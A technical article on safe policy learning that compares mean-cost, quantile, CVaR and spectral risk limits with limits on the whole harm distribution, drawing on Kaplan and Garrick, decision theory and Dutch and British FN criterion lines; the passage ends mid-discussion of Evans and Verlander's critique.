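# Safe policy learning with limits on the whole distribution of harm

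## Policies, costs and the risk profile

Safe policy learning is a field of machine learning and decision theory. Its aim is to find policies, or rules for choosing actions, that do a job well while keeping the harm they cause within stated limits. A policy might set drug doses in intensive care, steer a warehouse robot or produce a chatbot's replies. The same policy can lead to many outcomes, because the world is partly random and the policy may be too. Most of these outcomes may be harmless and a few very bad. A policy's risk profile is the full distribution of harm it can cause, with a probability for each amount.

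Most methods limit one summary of that profile, usually the average. Fewer methods limit the whole profile, so that harm of every size, from minor to catastrophic, stays below an agreed frequency.

### The standard problem

A policy is a rule that maps an observation to an action. The rule may be random. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to probability distributions over actions. Its setting is the Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each step has a reward, which measures progress on the task, and a cost, which measures harm. An episode is one complete run, and its rewards and costs add up to a total reward R and a total cost C. Both totals vary between episodes, even under the same policy.

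Language models fit the same framework, with one step per episode. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up of Safe RLHF, a training method that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. The prompt is the observation and the reply is the action. Two models trained on human preferences score the reply, one for helpfulness (the reward) and one for harmfulness (the cost).

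Writing E for the average over episodes, the usual problem is:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where d is a limit that someone has chosen in advance. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it in this per-episode form, and Safe RLHF has the same kind of constraint on its harmfulness score. Kushwaha and colleagues trace the formulation to Eitan Altman's 1999 work on constrained Markov decision processes. They also list alternatives, among them a limit that must hold at every single step and a cap on the probability of failure, but they assume expected cost for most of their survey because the theory for it is so well developed.

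That theory is easy because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The expected cost of a policy therefore depends only on how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Both the objective and the constraint are linear in those visit frequencies, so an ordinary linear program can find the best policy for a small known model. Most other summaries of C are not linear in the visit frequencies.

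Expected-cost limits are convenient, but *SteinGate* (2026) points out that they let a policy offset rare catastrophic failures with many safe runs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, observe that standard evaluations report the mean cost per episode but not how cost varies between episodes, so readers cannot tell whether the worst runs were tolerable.

### Two policies with the same average

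For example, policy A might incur a cost of 10 with probability 0.10, and policy B a cost of 100 with probability 0.01, with no cost otherwise. A could be a warehouse robot that scuffs a door frame on one run in ten, and B a robot that brings down a loaded shelf on one run in a hundred. Both have a mean cost of 1, since 10 × 0.10 = 100 × 0.01 = 1. With d = 1, both satisfy the standard constraint, so the optimiser picks whichever earns more reward.

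To see the difference one has to look at the full distribution of C, and there are three equivalent ways to write it down. The distribution function gives the probability that cost is at most x:

F(x) = P(C ≤ x)

The exceedance curve gives the probability that cost is at least x:

G(x) = P(C ≥ x)

If the cost has a continuous distribution, G(x) equals 1 − F(x). Otherwise, they differ only at values that occur with positive probability, such as 10 for policy A, because F(x) and G(x) both include the probability that the cost is exactly x. The exceedance curves of A and B are short enough to tabulate.

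| Cost level x | Policy A: P(C ≥ x) | Policy B: P(C ≥ x) |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| above 0, up to 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| above 10, up to 100 | 0 | 0.01 |
| above 100 | 0 | 0 |

The curves cross at a cost of 10. A is more likely than B to exceed any level below 10, and B is more likely to exceed any level between 10 and 100. When costs are never negative, the mean equals the area under the exceedance curve. For A this area is a rectangle 10 wide and 0.10 high, and for B it is a rectangle 100 wide and 0.01 high, so both policies have a mean cost of 1. A limit on average cost caps the area but does not control the curve's shape.

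The third description, the quantile function Q(p), swaps the axes. Q(p) is the smallest cost x for which F(x) ≥ p, so at least a fraction p of episodes have a cost of Q(p) or less. For A, Q(p) is 0 up to p = 0.90 and 10 beyond it. For B, Q(p) is 0 up to p = 0.99 and 100 beyond it.

### Squeezing the profile into one number

A risk measure reduces a risk profile to a single number, such as its mean. Much of the theory of other risk measures comes from finance, where C is the loss on a portfolio.

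The simplest measure is the quantile itself at a chosen level α, which bankers call value at risk, or VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, mention 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the common levels. At 0.95 the quantile is 10 for policy A and 0 for policy B. B looks safe because its failures all fall in the worst 1% of outcomes, and its quantile would still be 0 if each failure had a cost of a million. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain that VaR gives the *minimum* loss in the worst 5% of cases. They find it strange that risk managers ask for this more often than anything else, and argue that the natural question is what loss to *expect* in those cases.

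Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, answers the second question. It is the average cost over a stated worst fraction of outcomes, and the cleanest formula averages the quantiles above level α:

CVaR(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ Q(p) dp, with p running from α to 1

CVaR(0.95) is the average cost of the worst 5% of runs. For A, every run in the worst 5% costs 10, so the average is 10. For B, the worst 5% consists of the 1% of runs that cost 100 and another 4% that cost nothing, so the average is (0.01 × 100)/0.05 = 20. Over the worst 10%, the two policies tie again, because A's average is 10 and B's is (0.01 × 100)/0.10 = 10.

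Harmless runs make up 99% of B's total, so its worst 5% consists of the 1% of runs that cause harm and another 4% that are harmless. It is easy to include too many or too few of the harmless runs in the average. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) calls this division of the harmless runs splitting a probability atom. It writes CVaR as a weighted average of the quantile and the mean of all costs strictly above it, with weight (F(Q(α)) − α)/(1 − α) on the quantile. For B at α = 0.95, that weight is (0.99 − 0.95)/0.05 = 0.8, and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 100 is again 20. Averaging all costs at or above the quantile would instead give 1, because every run qualifies, and averaging only the costs strictly above it would give 100.

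Rockafellar and Uryasev also found a form that suits optimisation:

CVaR(α) = the minimum over c of { c + E[max(C − c, 0)] / (1 − α) }

The formula contains no quantile, but minimising over c also finds one, since the quantile is always among the values of c that attain the minimum. For B at 0.95, the expression in braces equals 20 + 0.8c when c is between 0 and 100 and rises as c falls below 0, so the minimum is 20 at c = 0. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed a distribution without jumps, which excludes A and B, but Sarykalin and colleagues note that the same formula can serve as the definition of CVaR for any distribution.

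The notation for CVaR is easy to misread because it differs between papers. Tetteh and Fleming use the subscript 0.1 for the worst 10%, where the finance papers would use 0.9. Acerbi and Tasche call the same quantity "expected shortfall".

CVaR treats everything inside the chosen tail alike and ignores everything outside it. A spectral risk measure relaxes both choices by averaging all the cost quantiles with a weight function φ:

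ρ(C) = ∫ φ(p) Q(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

The weights must be non-negative, average to one and never fall as p rises, so a worse outcome never counts for less than a milder one. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001) introduced the family. That paper uses profits instead of losses, so its weights run the other way; Chittepu and colleagues give the version for costs. Constant weights give the mean. Weights of zero up to α and 1/(1 − α) after it give CVaR. The quantile is not a member, because it puts all its weight on one point and none on anything worse. Many other weightings lie between the mean and CVaR. For example, the weights φ(p) = 2p rise steadily from the best outcome to the worst, and give 10 × (1 − 0.90²) = 1.90 for A and 100 × (1 − 0.99²) = 1.99 for B.

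| Summary of the profile | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| 95% quantile | 10 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 10 | 20 |
| Spectral measure with weights 2p | 1.90 | 1.99 |

A safety officer with only this table could call the policies equally safe, prefer B, or prefer A, depending on the row.

### Kaplan and Garrick: risk is the curve

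Engineers who study accidents met the same difficulty in the 1970s, when a US government study of reactor accidents, the Reactor Safety Study, published curves of how often accidents of each size might happen. Critics disputed both the curves and what they meant. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) set out to define the terms. They proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions, namely what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it happens. Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x) of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and they defined risk as the complete set of triplets.

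Adding up the scenarios' probabilities, from the most damaging scenario to the least, gives each scenario a running total equal to the probability of damage at least as great as its own. Plotting these totals against damage produces a staircase. Since a scenario such as "pipe break" stands for many breaks of different sizes, Kaplan and Garrick treat the staircase as an approximation to a smooth risk curve. "Risk curve" is an older name for the exceedance curve.

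For a policy, a scenario is a way an episode can go, the policy and its environment together determine its probability, and the cost function gives the damage. The curve omits the scenarios in the triplets, so two robots that cause the same costs equally often have the same risk profile, even if one falls down stairs and the other starts fires.

Kaplan and Garrick find the formula "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare, severe scenario with a common, mild one, as happens with A and B. With several scenarios, the product becomes the mean of the curve, which they also reject because a "single number is not a big enough concept" to communicate risk. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, keeps the expected value as its primary definition but pairs it with an exceedance curve, because the single value doesn't show whether the total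 comes from many small accidents or a few huge ones.

Kaplan and Garrick then say that a single curve is also not enough to describe risk. They distinguish frequency, the result of repeating something many times, from probability, a degree of belief. Running the policy for millions of episodes would produce one definite curve of frequencies. Nobody has run it that long, so an analyst cannot be sure which curve it would be and should present a family of curves, each with a level of confidence. At each level of damage, the 90% curve gives a frequency that the analyst is 90% confident the true frequency does not exceed.

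Policy B shows why the extra layer matters. Suppose an engineer thinks the robot's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. The average is 1%, so the single exceedance curve is the one in the first table, which doesn't show that the true rate may be 1.5%. If the engineer then runs 100 test episodes and sees no failure, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of about 73% for the lower rate and 27% for the higher, so the worse curve is still plausible. A policy with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass the same test 37% of the time.

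The family of curves still covers only the scenarios on the list. To account for scenarios nobody has thought of, Kaplan and Garrick add a residual category, "other", and use Bayes' theorem to estimate its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. This is a sensible way to estimate the frequency, but it gives no guidance on how much damage to assign to an accident no one has imagined. That damage estimate may be the number that matters most for a limit on extreme harm.

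The three questions are still used. *Risk*, a definition page of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), repeats them almost word for word. The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* adds a fourth question about how confident the analysts are in their answers, which is what the family of curves represents. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the triplets to harms that advanced AI systems cause or make worse.

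### Setting limits on a curve

If risk is a curve, it is not always possible to say which of two options is safer. Kaplan and Garrick draw two designs whose curves cross, as those of A and B do, and conclude that neither risk is bigger than the other. Assigning a disutility to each level of damage and taking the average gives a ranking, but they warn that this discards a great deal of information. A limit on the whole profile doesn't need a ranking, because it only requires deciding whether a given curve is admissible. There are two ways to decide this.

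The first is a limit line, a fixed curve that the exceedance curve must stay on or below at every cost level. The TU Delft chapter describes how industries, starting with nuclear power, have used such curves for deaths, both to display risk and to limit it. A line that allows a probability of 0.10 for costs up to 10 and 0.001 for anything higher would admit policy A and exclude policy B. A fixed line fits poorly with Kaplan and Garrick's view that no risk is acceptable in isolation, only as part of the option with the best mix of cost, benefit and risk. On that view, a large risk may be worth taking for a large benefit, and a small one may be inexcusable if it is easy to avoid.

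The second way is to compare the new policy with a benchmark, often the cost distribution of a policy already in use, and require the new policy to be at least as safe at every level. Chittepu and colleagues base their training method for language models on such a comparison, using the model before safety training as the benchmark. The test rejects a switch between A and B in either direction, because moving from A to B makes a cost of 100 possible, and moving from B to A raises the probability of a cost of at least 10 from 0.01 to 0.10.

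## Is one risk measure enough?

A limit on a whole curve is harder to state and satisfy than a limit on one number, so it needs justification. The usual argument for it has three premises.

1. Two policies can have the same value of a risk measure and very different risk profiles.
2. An optimiser working under a limit on one measure tends to move harm to wherever that measure is blind.
3. The people who bear the harm, or the regulator acting for them, disagree about the right measure or cannot state it.

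The conclusion is that the limit should apply to the profile itself.

### Same number, different harm

Premise 1 holds for every risk measure, because many different curves can have the same value. Policies A and B are an example for the mean, and Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Expectations*, raise the same objection to machine learning's general reliance on averages.

Limiting only the mean cost would be harmless if, in practice, policies with similar means also had similar tails. Tetteh and Fleming checked this by running trained policies for 100 episodes each on simulated navigation tasks, with a cost budget of 25. Constrained policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, had a mean cost of 19 on one task, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. In all nine pairings of algorithm and task, the worst 10% averaged more than 25. However, the other eight pairings also exceeded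 the limit on the mean, so checking only the mean would have missed the problem in just one case, and the policy in that case barely did its task.

### Where an optimiser puts the harm

Premise 2 is the stronger claim that limiting a risk measure makes whatever that measure misses matter more. How well this holds depends on the measure.

**The mean.** A limit on mean harm lets the optimiser pick whichever policy earns more reward, however that policy's harm is distributed, as with policies A and B. *BCPPO* (2026) gives a formula for how bad the rare runs can be. A policy that causes no harm in 95% of runs and harm L in the rest meets the limit whenever 0.05 × L does. With a limit of 25, L can be as high as 500.

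A limit on the mean still restricts large costs to some extent. When costs are never negative and their mean is at most d, Markov's inequality gives P(C ≥ x) ≤ d/x, which is a loose limit line. This line falls only in inverse proportion to the size of the harm, so an accident a thousand times worse need only be a thousand times rarer.

A limit of 20 on the 95% quantile of harm does not restrict how harmful the worst 5% of runs can be. Suppose that out of 100 runs by a robot, 90 cause no harm, six cause 30 units and four cause 50. The 95% quantile is 30, which exceeds the limit. Suppose also that the robot has a fixed amount of care to divide among its runs, so reducing the harm in one run adds the same amount to another. The smallest change that meets the limit is to lower five of the 30s to 20 and add 10 to each of the other five harmful runs. The quantile is now 20 and the mean has not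 changed, but the average harm in the worst five runs has risen from 46 to 56.

Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), derived this behaviour for an investor who maximises expected utility while keeping the probability of falling below a wealth floor at or under a set level. When the limit binds, the investor insures against moderately bad market outcomes but leaves the very worst ones uninsured, up to exactly the permitted probability, because they are the most expensive to insure against and the limit ignores the size of losses. The investor pays for the insurance by accepting less wealth in the worst outcomes than an investor with no limit would have, which makes large losses larger. Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected loss instead, and show that this makes losses smaller when they occur.

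**CVaR.** A limit of 20 on the average of the worst 5% allows any of these policies:

| Policy | Average of the worst 5% | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 20 on every run | 20 | 20 |
| Cost 20 on 5% of runs, otherwise 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Cost 1,000 on 0.1% of runs, otherwise 0 | 20 | 1 |

The first two rows differ only outside the tail, and the last two differ only in how harm is distributed within the tail. As with the mean, non-negative costs limit the probability of large costs. For x above 20, the probability of a cost of at least x is at most 0.05 × 20/x.

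If outcomes can also be gains, that ceiling disappears. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, consider a trader who is cautious about gains but reckless about losses, perhaps because the worst personal consequence is losing a job. The trader could take a position that gains 100 with probability 99.9% and otherwise makes a large loss. Most of the worst 5% of outcomes are then gains of 100, which offset the rare loss, so that loss can be 5,900 while the average loss over the worst 5% is still 20. If the rare loss has a probability of 0.01%, it can be 59,900. Selling promises to pay out in the worst outcomes helps to finance the position, because they fetch a high price. Armstrong and Brigo prove that if this price rises without bound, as it does in the standard Black–Scholes model of option markets, a CVaR limit does not reduce the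 trader's best achievable expected utility.

Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, extend the result to all coherent risk measures, a class that includes CVaR and the spectral measures. The result holds because doubling a position doubles its measured risk. If a trader can find a position that costs nothing, might make money and has a measured risk of zero or less, the trader can multiply it indefinitely. Whether such positions exist depends on the market. With normally distributed returns and a limit on the worst 1%, they exist only if the expected excess return is more than 2.665 times its standard deviation, which is unrealistic over a year or less. For options on the S&P 500 share index, their existence depends heavily on the probability model, and the limit is useless under some plausible models with fat tails. *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and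 ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (2020) likewise finds that the constraint is ineffective in markets that offer too much return for the risk.

Other papers on similar investors reach less pessimistic conclusions. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk- and Expected Shortfall-based risk measures* (2020) studies a company driven by its surplus and finds that the limit restrains it. The company insures a wide range of intermediate outcomes and becomes less likely to default completely. In the worst outcomes its wealth is zero, as it would have been without the limit, so it cannot exploit unlimited losses. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) proposes imposing the quantile or CVaR limit throughout the trading period instead of only at the start, which makes it effective again.

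Like the reckless trader, a safe-learning algorithm is not penalized for how bad the remaining accidents are once its constraint holds, because its objective is expected reward, which does not include cost. But its costs are usually non-negative, so good runs cannot offset disasters inside the tail, and many environments offer no reward for making accidents rarer and worse. Premise 2 is therefore convincing for quantile limits, but for the mean and CVaR it depends on whether the environment lets the policy gain reward by making accidents rarer and worse.

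### Who chooses the measure?

Cen and colleagues observe that people who combine an average with a risk measure usually choose the measure and its weight ad hoc. Regulators have also changed which measure they favor. Basak and Shapiro report that from 1998 large banks could use value at risk to set their capital reserves. By 2012–13 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, had endorsed expected shortfall, the bankers' name for CVaR.

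Choosing a risk measure is even harder when a policy affects many people. A patient, a hospital and an insurer may all want fewer dosing errors, yet disagree about how many minor errors are as bad as one death. They can still all approve a policy that makes harm at or above every level less likely. This condition, called dominance, is appealing because everyone whose disutility rises with cost can agree on it.

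A fixed limit line doesn't easily avoid the disagreement, because someone has to choose the line. Bignozzi, Burzoni and Munari (2018), in *Risk measures based on benchmark loss distributions*, start from such a line, a curve that gives the maximum acceptable probability for each size of loss. Their risk measure is the smallest amount of capital that must be added to a position for it to meet those limits. The result is a single number, but computing it requires the whole curve, and choosing that curve is still the hard part.

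### The case for expected disutility

The most serious objection to the argument is that expected disutility, E[v(C)], is already a suitable single number to limit or minimise. It uses every part of the distribution, and v(C), the disutility assigned to each cost C, can make large harms count for as much as anyone likes. With v(C) = C², policy A scores 0.10 × 10² = 10 and policy B scores 0.01 × 100² = 100. A limit of 10 on this score also caps the probability of a cost of at least x at 10/x², which falls much faster as x increases than the cap from a limit on the mean.

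Armstrong and Brigo's results support this. Their 2019 paper shows that a limit on expected utility can restrain even the reckless trader in a wide class of markets, provided the market offers no true arbitrage, which is a chance of profit with no risk of loss. The disutility of a loss only has to grow slightly faster than the loss itself, for example as the loss raised to the power 1.01.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out another argument, this one from first principles. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed four axioms for preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Completeness requires that a person can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity rules out cyclic preferences. Continuity requires that, for three lotteries ranked from best to worst, some mixture of the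 best and the worst is as good as the middle one. Anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms and a fourth, independence, ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. For a decision about harm, disutility is the negative of that function.

The argument depends mostly on independence, which requires that if lottery L₁ is at least as good as L₂, mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportions does not reverse the ranking. The rationale is that the third lottery adds the same thing to both mixtures, so it should not affect how they compare.

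CVaR violates this axiom. Suppose a steady robot does 10 units of harm on every run, while an erratic robot does 50 units on one run in ten and none on the rest. The average harm over the worst 10% of runs is 10 for the steady robot and 50 for the erratic one, so the steady robot ranks as safer. Now suppose that whichever robot is chosen will run on only one day in ten and do no harm on the other days. The steady robot still scores 10, but the erratic robot now does 50 units of harm on only 1% of days, so it scores 5. Adding the same idle days to both robots has reversed their ranking. A defender of expected utility would see this as a reason to stop using CVaR to choose between options.

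However, the axioms do not quite justify a safety limit. A person who follows them maximises one total that includes both reward and harm, so a large enough reward could outweigh any finite harm. Under a limit on E[v(C)], no reward can make up for harm beyond a fixed point, so the limit needs some further justification, such as a division of authority between the regulator and the operator.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

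Many people's considered preferences also violate independence. In the Allais paradox, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No utility function gives both preferences. If each option is a draw from 100 numbered tickets, then in both choices 89 tickets pay the same whichever option is chosen. The options differ only on the other eleven tickets, where one option pays $1 million on all eleven and the other pays $5 million on ten and nothing on one.

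The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks these preferences can be rational. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2015), defends the theory of risk-weighted expected utility, or REU, which adds a third ingredient to utilities and probabilities. This is a risk function r, which describes how much a person cares about what happens in better outcomes compared with worse ones. With outcomes ordered from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ:

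REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

where pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something later in the list. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person has a convex r, such as r(p) = p², which shrinks improvements that are unlikely. A coin toss for 100 or nothing is then worth 0.5² × 100 = 25 instead of 50.

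The same function can produce the Allais preferences. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. The 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.020, more than the 11% chance of $1 million, which scores 0.11² = 0.0121. The sure million scores 1, and the lottery that might pay nothing scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. Under expected utility, that lottery would score 1.09 and rank above the sure million.

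If utility is the negative of cost, REU with r(p) = p² is −1.90 for policy A and −1.99 for policy B. The spectral measure with weights 2p gives the same values with the opposite sign. In general, when utility is linear in cost and r is smooth and convex, REU is the negative of a spectral risk measure whose weights are the slope of r. REU also covers CVaR, using an r that is zero up to level α and then rises in a straight line to one. Buchak's theory therefore gives a philosophical defence of spectral measures. It offers less support for limiting the whole profile, because REU is also a single number.

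Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who defends expected utility, replies in two ways. First, he redescribes the outcomes. A loss under a risky policy may be a different outcome from an equal loss under a safe one, and with sufficiently detailed descriptions, an REU maximiser becomes an expected-utility maximiser. Buchak accepts that the construction is consistent but doubts that it means anything. In one example with r(p) = p², the redescribed utilities rank the best outcome (2.4) below the worst (5.1). Subtracting 3 from every original utility changes no preference, but the redescribed utilities then rank the best outcome (1.2) above the worst (0).

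Pettigrew's second reply is that cautious valuations are less accurate. Suppose someone can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, with 100 for a winning bet, nothing for a losing one and 50 for not betting. An expected-utility maximiser values either bet at 50, and Buchak's cautious agent values it at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, the cautious agent's total squared error is 6,250.5, against 5,000.5 for the expected-utility maximiser. Buchak answers that the purpose of a decision theory is to rank options, and that estimating their payoffs is a different task. Someone who cares more about bad outcomes will also care more about errors in estimating them. Buchak concedes that REU values can then no longer be read as attempts at accurate estimates in the ordinary sense.

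Briggs (2015), in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of the same name, describes expected utility as the reigning orthodoxy. Briggs's own objection, as Buchak reports it, concerns choices made over time, and the two robots can illustrate it. An operator who ranks by the average of the worst 10% prefers the erratic robot before knowing whether today is a running day, but prefers the steady one after learning that it is. Suppose someone offers to reveal the day in advance and to reduce every accident's cost by 1. The operator foresees switching to the steady robot, which would score 9 when judged before the day is revealed, and refuses the offer in order to keep the erratic robot at 5. The operator has then turned down free information and lower accident costs, even though accepting both and staying with the erratic robot would have scored 4.9.

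Buchak has two answers. If a person is a series of separate selves, each choosing for its own moment, none of them could ever choose the 4.9 plan, since today's self cannot bind tomorrow's. If a person can instead settle on a plan and keep to it, the operator takes the gift and the problem disappears. The second answer suits a machine well, since its designers can fix a whole policy in advance. Briggs also objects that under REU the parts of a plan have no stable value of their own, which makes complicated decisions harder to simplify. This objection applies to machines too, because most planning algorithms value the parts separately.

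Buchak and these critics can accept that the mean, the quantile and CVaR have blind spots. A defender of expected utility grants premise 1 but replies that, with the right disutility function, two policies with equal scores are equally good, whatever their curves look like. Buchak can say the same about the right pair of utility and risk functions. On both views, premise 2 loses its force, because an optimiser that shifts harm without changing the score has done nothing objectionable. But both must reject premise 3, since their proposals need someone who can state the functions. If the stated disutility levels off at a harm of 1,000 by mistake, a harm of a million counts as no worse than a harm of 1,000. The case for limiting the whole profile therefore rests mainly on disagreement and on the risk of getting the functions wrong.

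### The price of more limits

Each extra limit rules out some policies, so the best achievable reward can only fall or stay the same. Suppose policy A earns a reward of 10, policy B earns 12, and leaving the robot idle earns nothing and harms no one. With a mean-cost limit of 1, the best policy is B, which earns 12. Suppose we also limit the probability of a cost of 10 or more to 0.05, and the probability of a cost of 100 or more to 0.001. The best random mixture then uses A 49% of the time and B 10% of the time, leaves the robot idle for the rest, and earns 6.1.

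The limits may also be impossible to meet. If an idle robot blocks a fire exit and causes a harm of 10 one time in ten, no mixture satisfies both limits. A drug-dosing policy could easily have the same problem, because giving no treatment also harms patients.

On a navigation task crowded with hazards, Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stronger constraints, including some that targeted the tail directly. As the penalties grew, reward fell towards zero, but average harm in the worst 10% of episodes stayed above about 130, against a limit of 25. They could not isolate the cause, which may lie in the training methods or in the task. On two simulated locomotion tasks, several methods brought the tail within the limit without a collapse in reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that success depends on whether a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding.

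An ordinary limit on mean cost, with the budget set lower than required, was one of the methods that worked on locomotion. A single risk measure can be enough when the available policies differ mainly in how much harm they cause rather than in how that harm is distributed. In the extreme case, where every policy's cost is the same random quantity multiplied by a different factor, any positive mean, quantile or CVaR determines the whole cost distribution.

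A single spectral measure can also be adequate when one accountable decision-maker can state its weights. The weights should keep rising up to the worst outcome. For example, the weight φ(p) = 1/(2√(1 − p)) grows without bound. With this weight, a cost of x that occurs with probability q scores x√q, so policy A scores 3.2 and policy B scores 10. If costs are non-negative, a limit of 10 on this measure allows a cost of 10,000 at most once in a million runs, whereas a limit of 10 on the average of the worst 5% allows it up to 50 times in a million.

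## Fixed limits at every level of harm

A policy meets a limit line L when its exceedance curve never rises above the line:

P(C ≥ x) ≤ L(x) for every x

Where L(x) is 1 or more, the line imposes no limit, so it can leave minor harms alone.

Such lines come from industrial safety, where engineers plot the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. The result is an FN curve, and a limit on the same plot is an FN criterion line. TU Delft dates the first FN curves to the 1960s.

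### The slope of the line

Both axes of an FN plot are logarithmic, and most criterion lines are straight on them. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives the general formula, which with K for the constant is:

L(n) = K/n^α

K is the highest permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death, and α is the slope of the line. Accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer with a slope of 1, or a hundred times rarer with a slope of 2. The chapter calls the first line risk neutral and the second risk averse.

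The slope of the limit can determine which policies are allowed. Suppose policy A causes a cost of 10 with probability 0.10, and policy B causes a cost of 100 with probability 0.01. Both are exactly at the limit on the line 1/x. On the steeper line 10/x², A is still exactly at the limit, but B is ten times over it, because the limit for a cost of 100 is now a probability of 0.001.

### Two lines that regulators have used

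The *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004), a Dutch decree on sites that handle dangerous substances, gives reference values of 10⁻⁵ a year for accidents with 10 or more deaths, 10⁻⁷ for 100 or more, and 10⁻⁹ for 1,000 or more. All three lie on the line 0.001/n², which has a slope of 2.

The decree allows a site to exceed these values, but an authority that grants a permit must compare the site's risk with them in its written reasons. Those reasons must also discuss how to reduce the risk and whether people nearby could get to safety. According to TU Delft, the authority must justify the risk even if the curve stays below the line. The decree's strict limit applies to a different quantity, the yearly probability that an accident would kill someone who stayed at one spot, unprotected, all the time. For new sites, this probability may not exceed one in a million at homes,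 schools and hospitals.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published a single point instead of a line. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if such an accident is estimated to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. The criterion comes from a political judgement about the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on their risk, and ministers deemed it just tolerable after improvements. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines, not rigid benchmarks, and warns that this one may not suit burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

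HSE's later *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of chemical sites and since withdrawn, extends the point to a line by assuming a slope of 1. The line is 0.01/n, because 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01.

| Deaths in one accident | Dutch line, 0.001/n² | British point extended, 0.01/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in 1,000 years |
| 50 or more | once in 2.5 million years | once in 5,000 years |
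| 100 or more | once in 10 million years | once in 10,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | once in a billion years | once in 100,000 years |

The two lines have different functions. The British one marks where risk becomes intolerable, and operators below it must still reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Even so, the factor of 10,000 between the lines at 1,000 deaths is very large, and most of it comes from the choice of slope.

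### Turning a line into constraints on a policy

An FN line limits accidents per year, while the exceedance curve of a learned policy usually gives probabilities per episode. If a fleet of robots runs 10,000 episodes a year, the limit for each episode is the yearly limit divided by 10,000. The British line would then allow an accident with 100 or more deaths once in 100 million episodes, which is far too rare for ordinary testing to check directly.

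In practice, a designer picks a finite list of cost levels and solves:

maximise E[R] subject to P(C ≥ xᵢ) ≤ ℓᵢ for i = 1, …, k

Setting each ℓᵢ equal to L(xᵢ) lets a policy exceed the line between levels. With the line 1/x and checks at 10 and 20, a policy could cause a harm of 19 with probability 0.10, although the line allows only 0.053. The designer can prevent this by setting each limit to the line's value at the next level up, so that the limit at 10 becomes 1/20. This is up to twice as strict as necessary, but spacing the levels more closely reduces the excess. Above the last level, the designer needs either a maximum possible harm or a line that stops falling.

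Each constraint is a standard expected-cost constraint, because P(C ≥ x) is the average of a quantity that equals 1 if the episode's total cost reaches x and 0 otherwise. However, whether an episode reaches x depends on the cost so far, so the planner has to track it.

### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that using FN-criterion lines leads to unreasonable and inconsistent judgements. They recommend minimising expected disutility instead. Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restates their argument step by step.

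The system passes if the ratio of its frequency F(n) to the line's value L(n) is at most 1 at every number of deaths n. Evans and Verlander use the largest of these ratios to measure how intolerable the system is. Choosing the system whose largest ratio is lowest is a minimax rule, meaning that it minimises a maximum.

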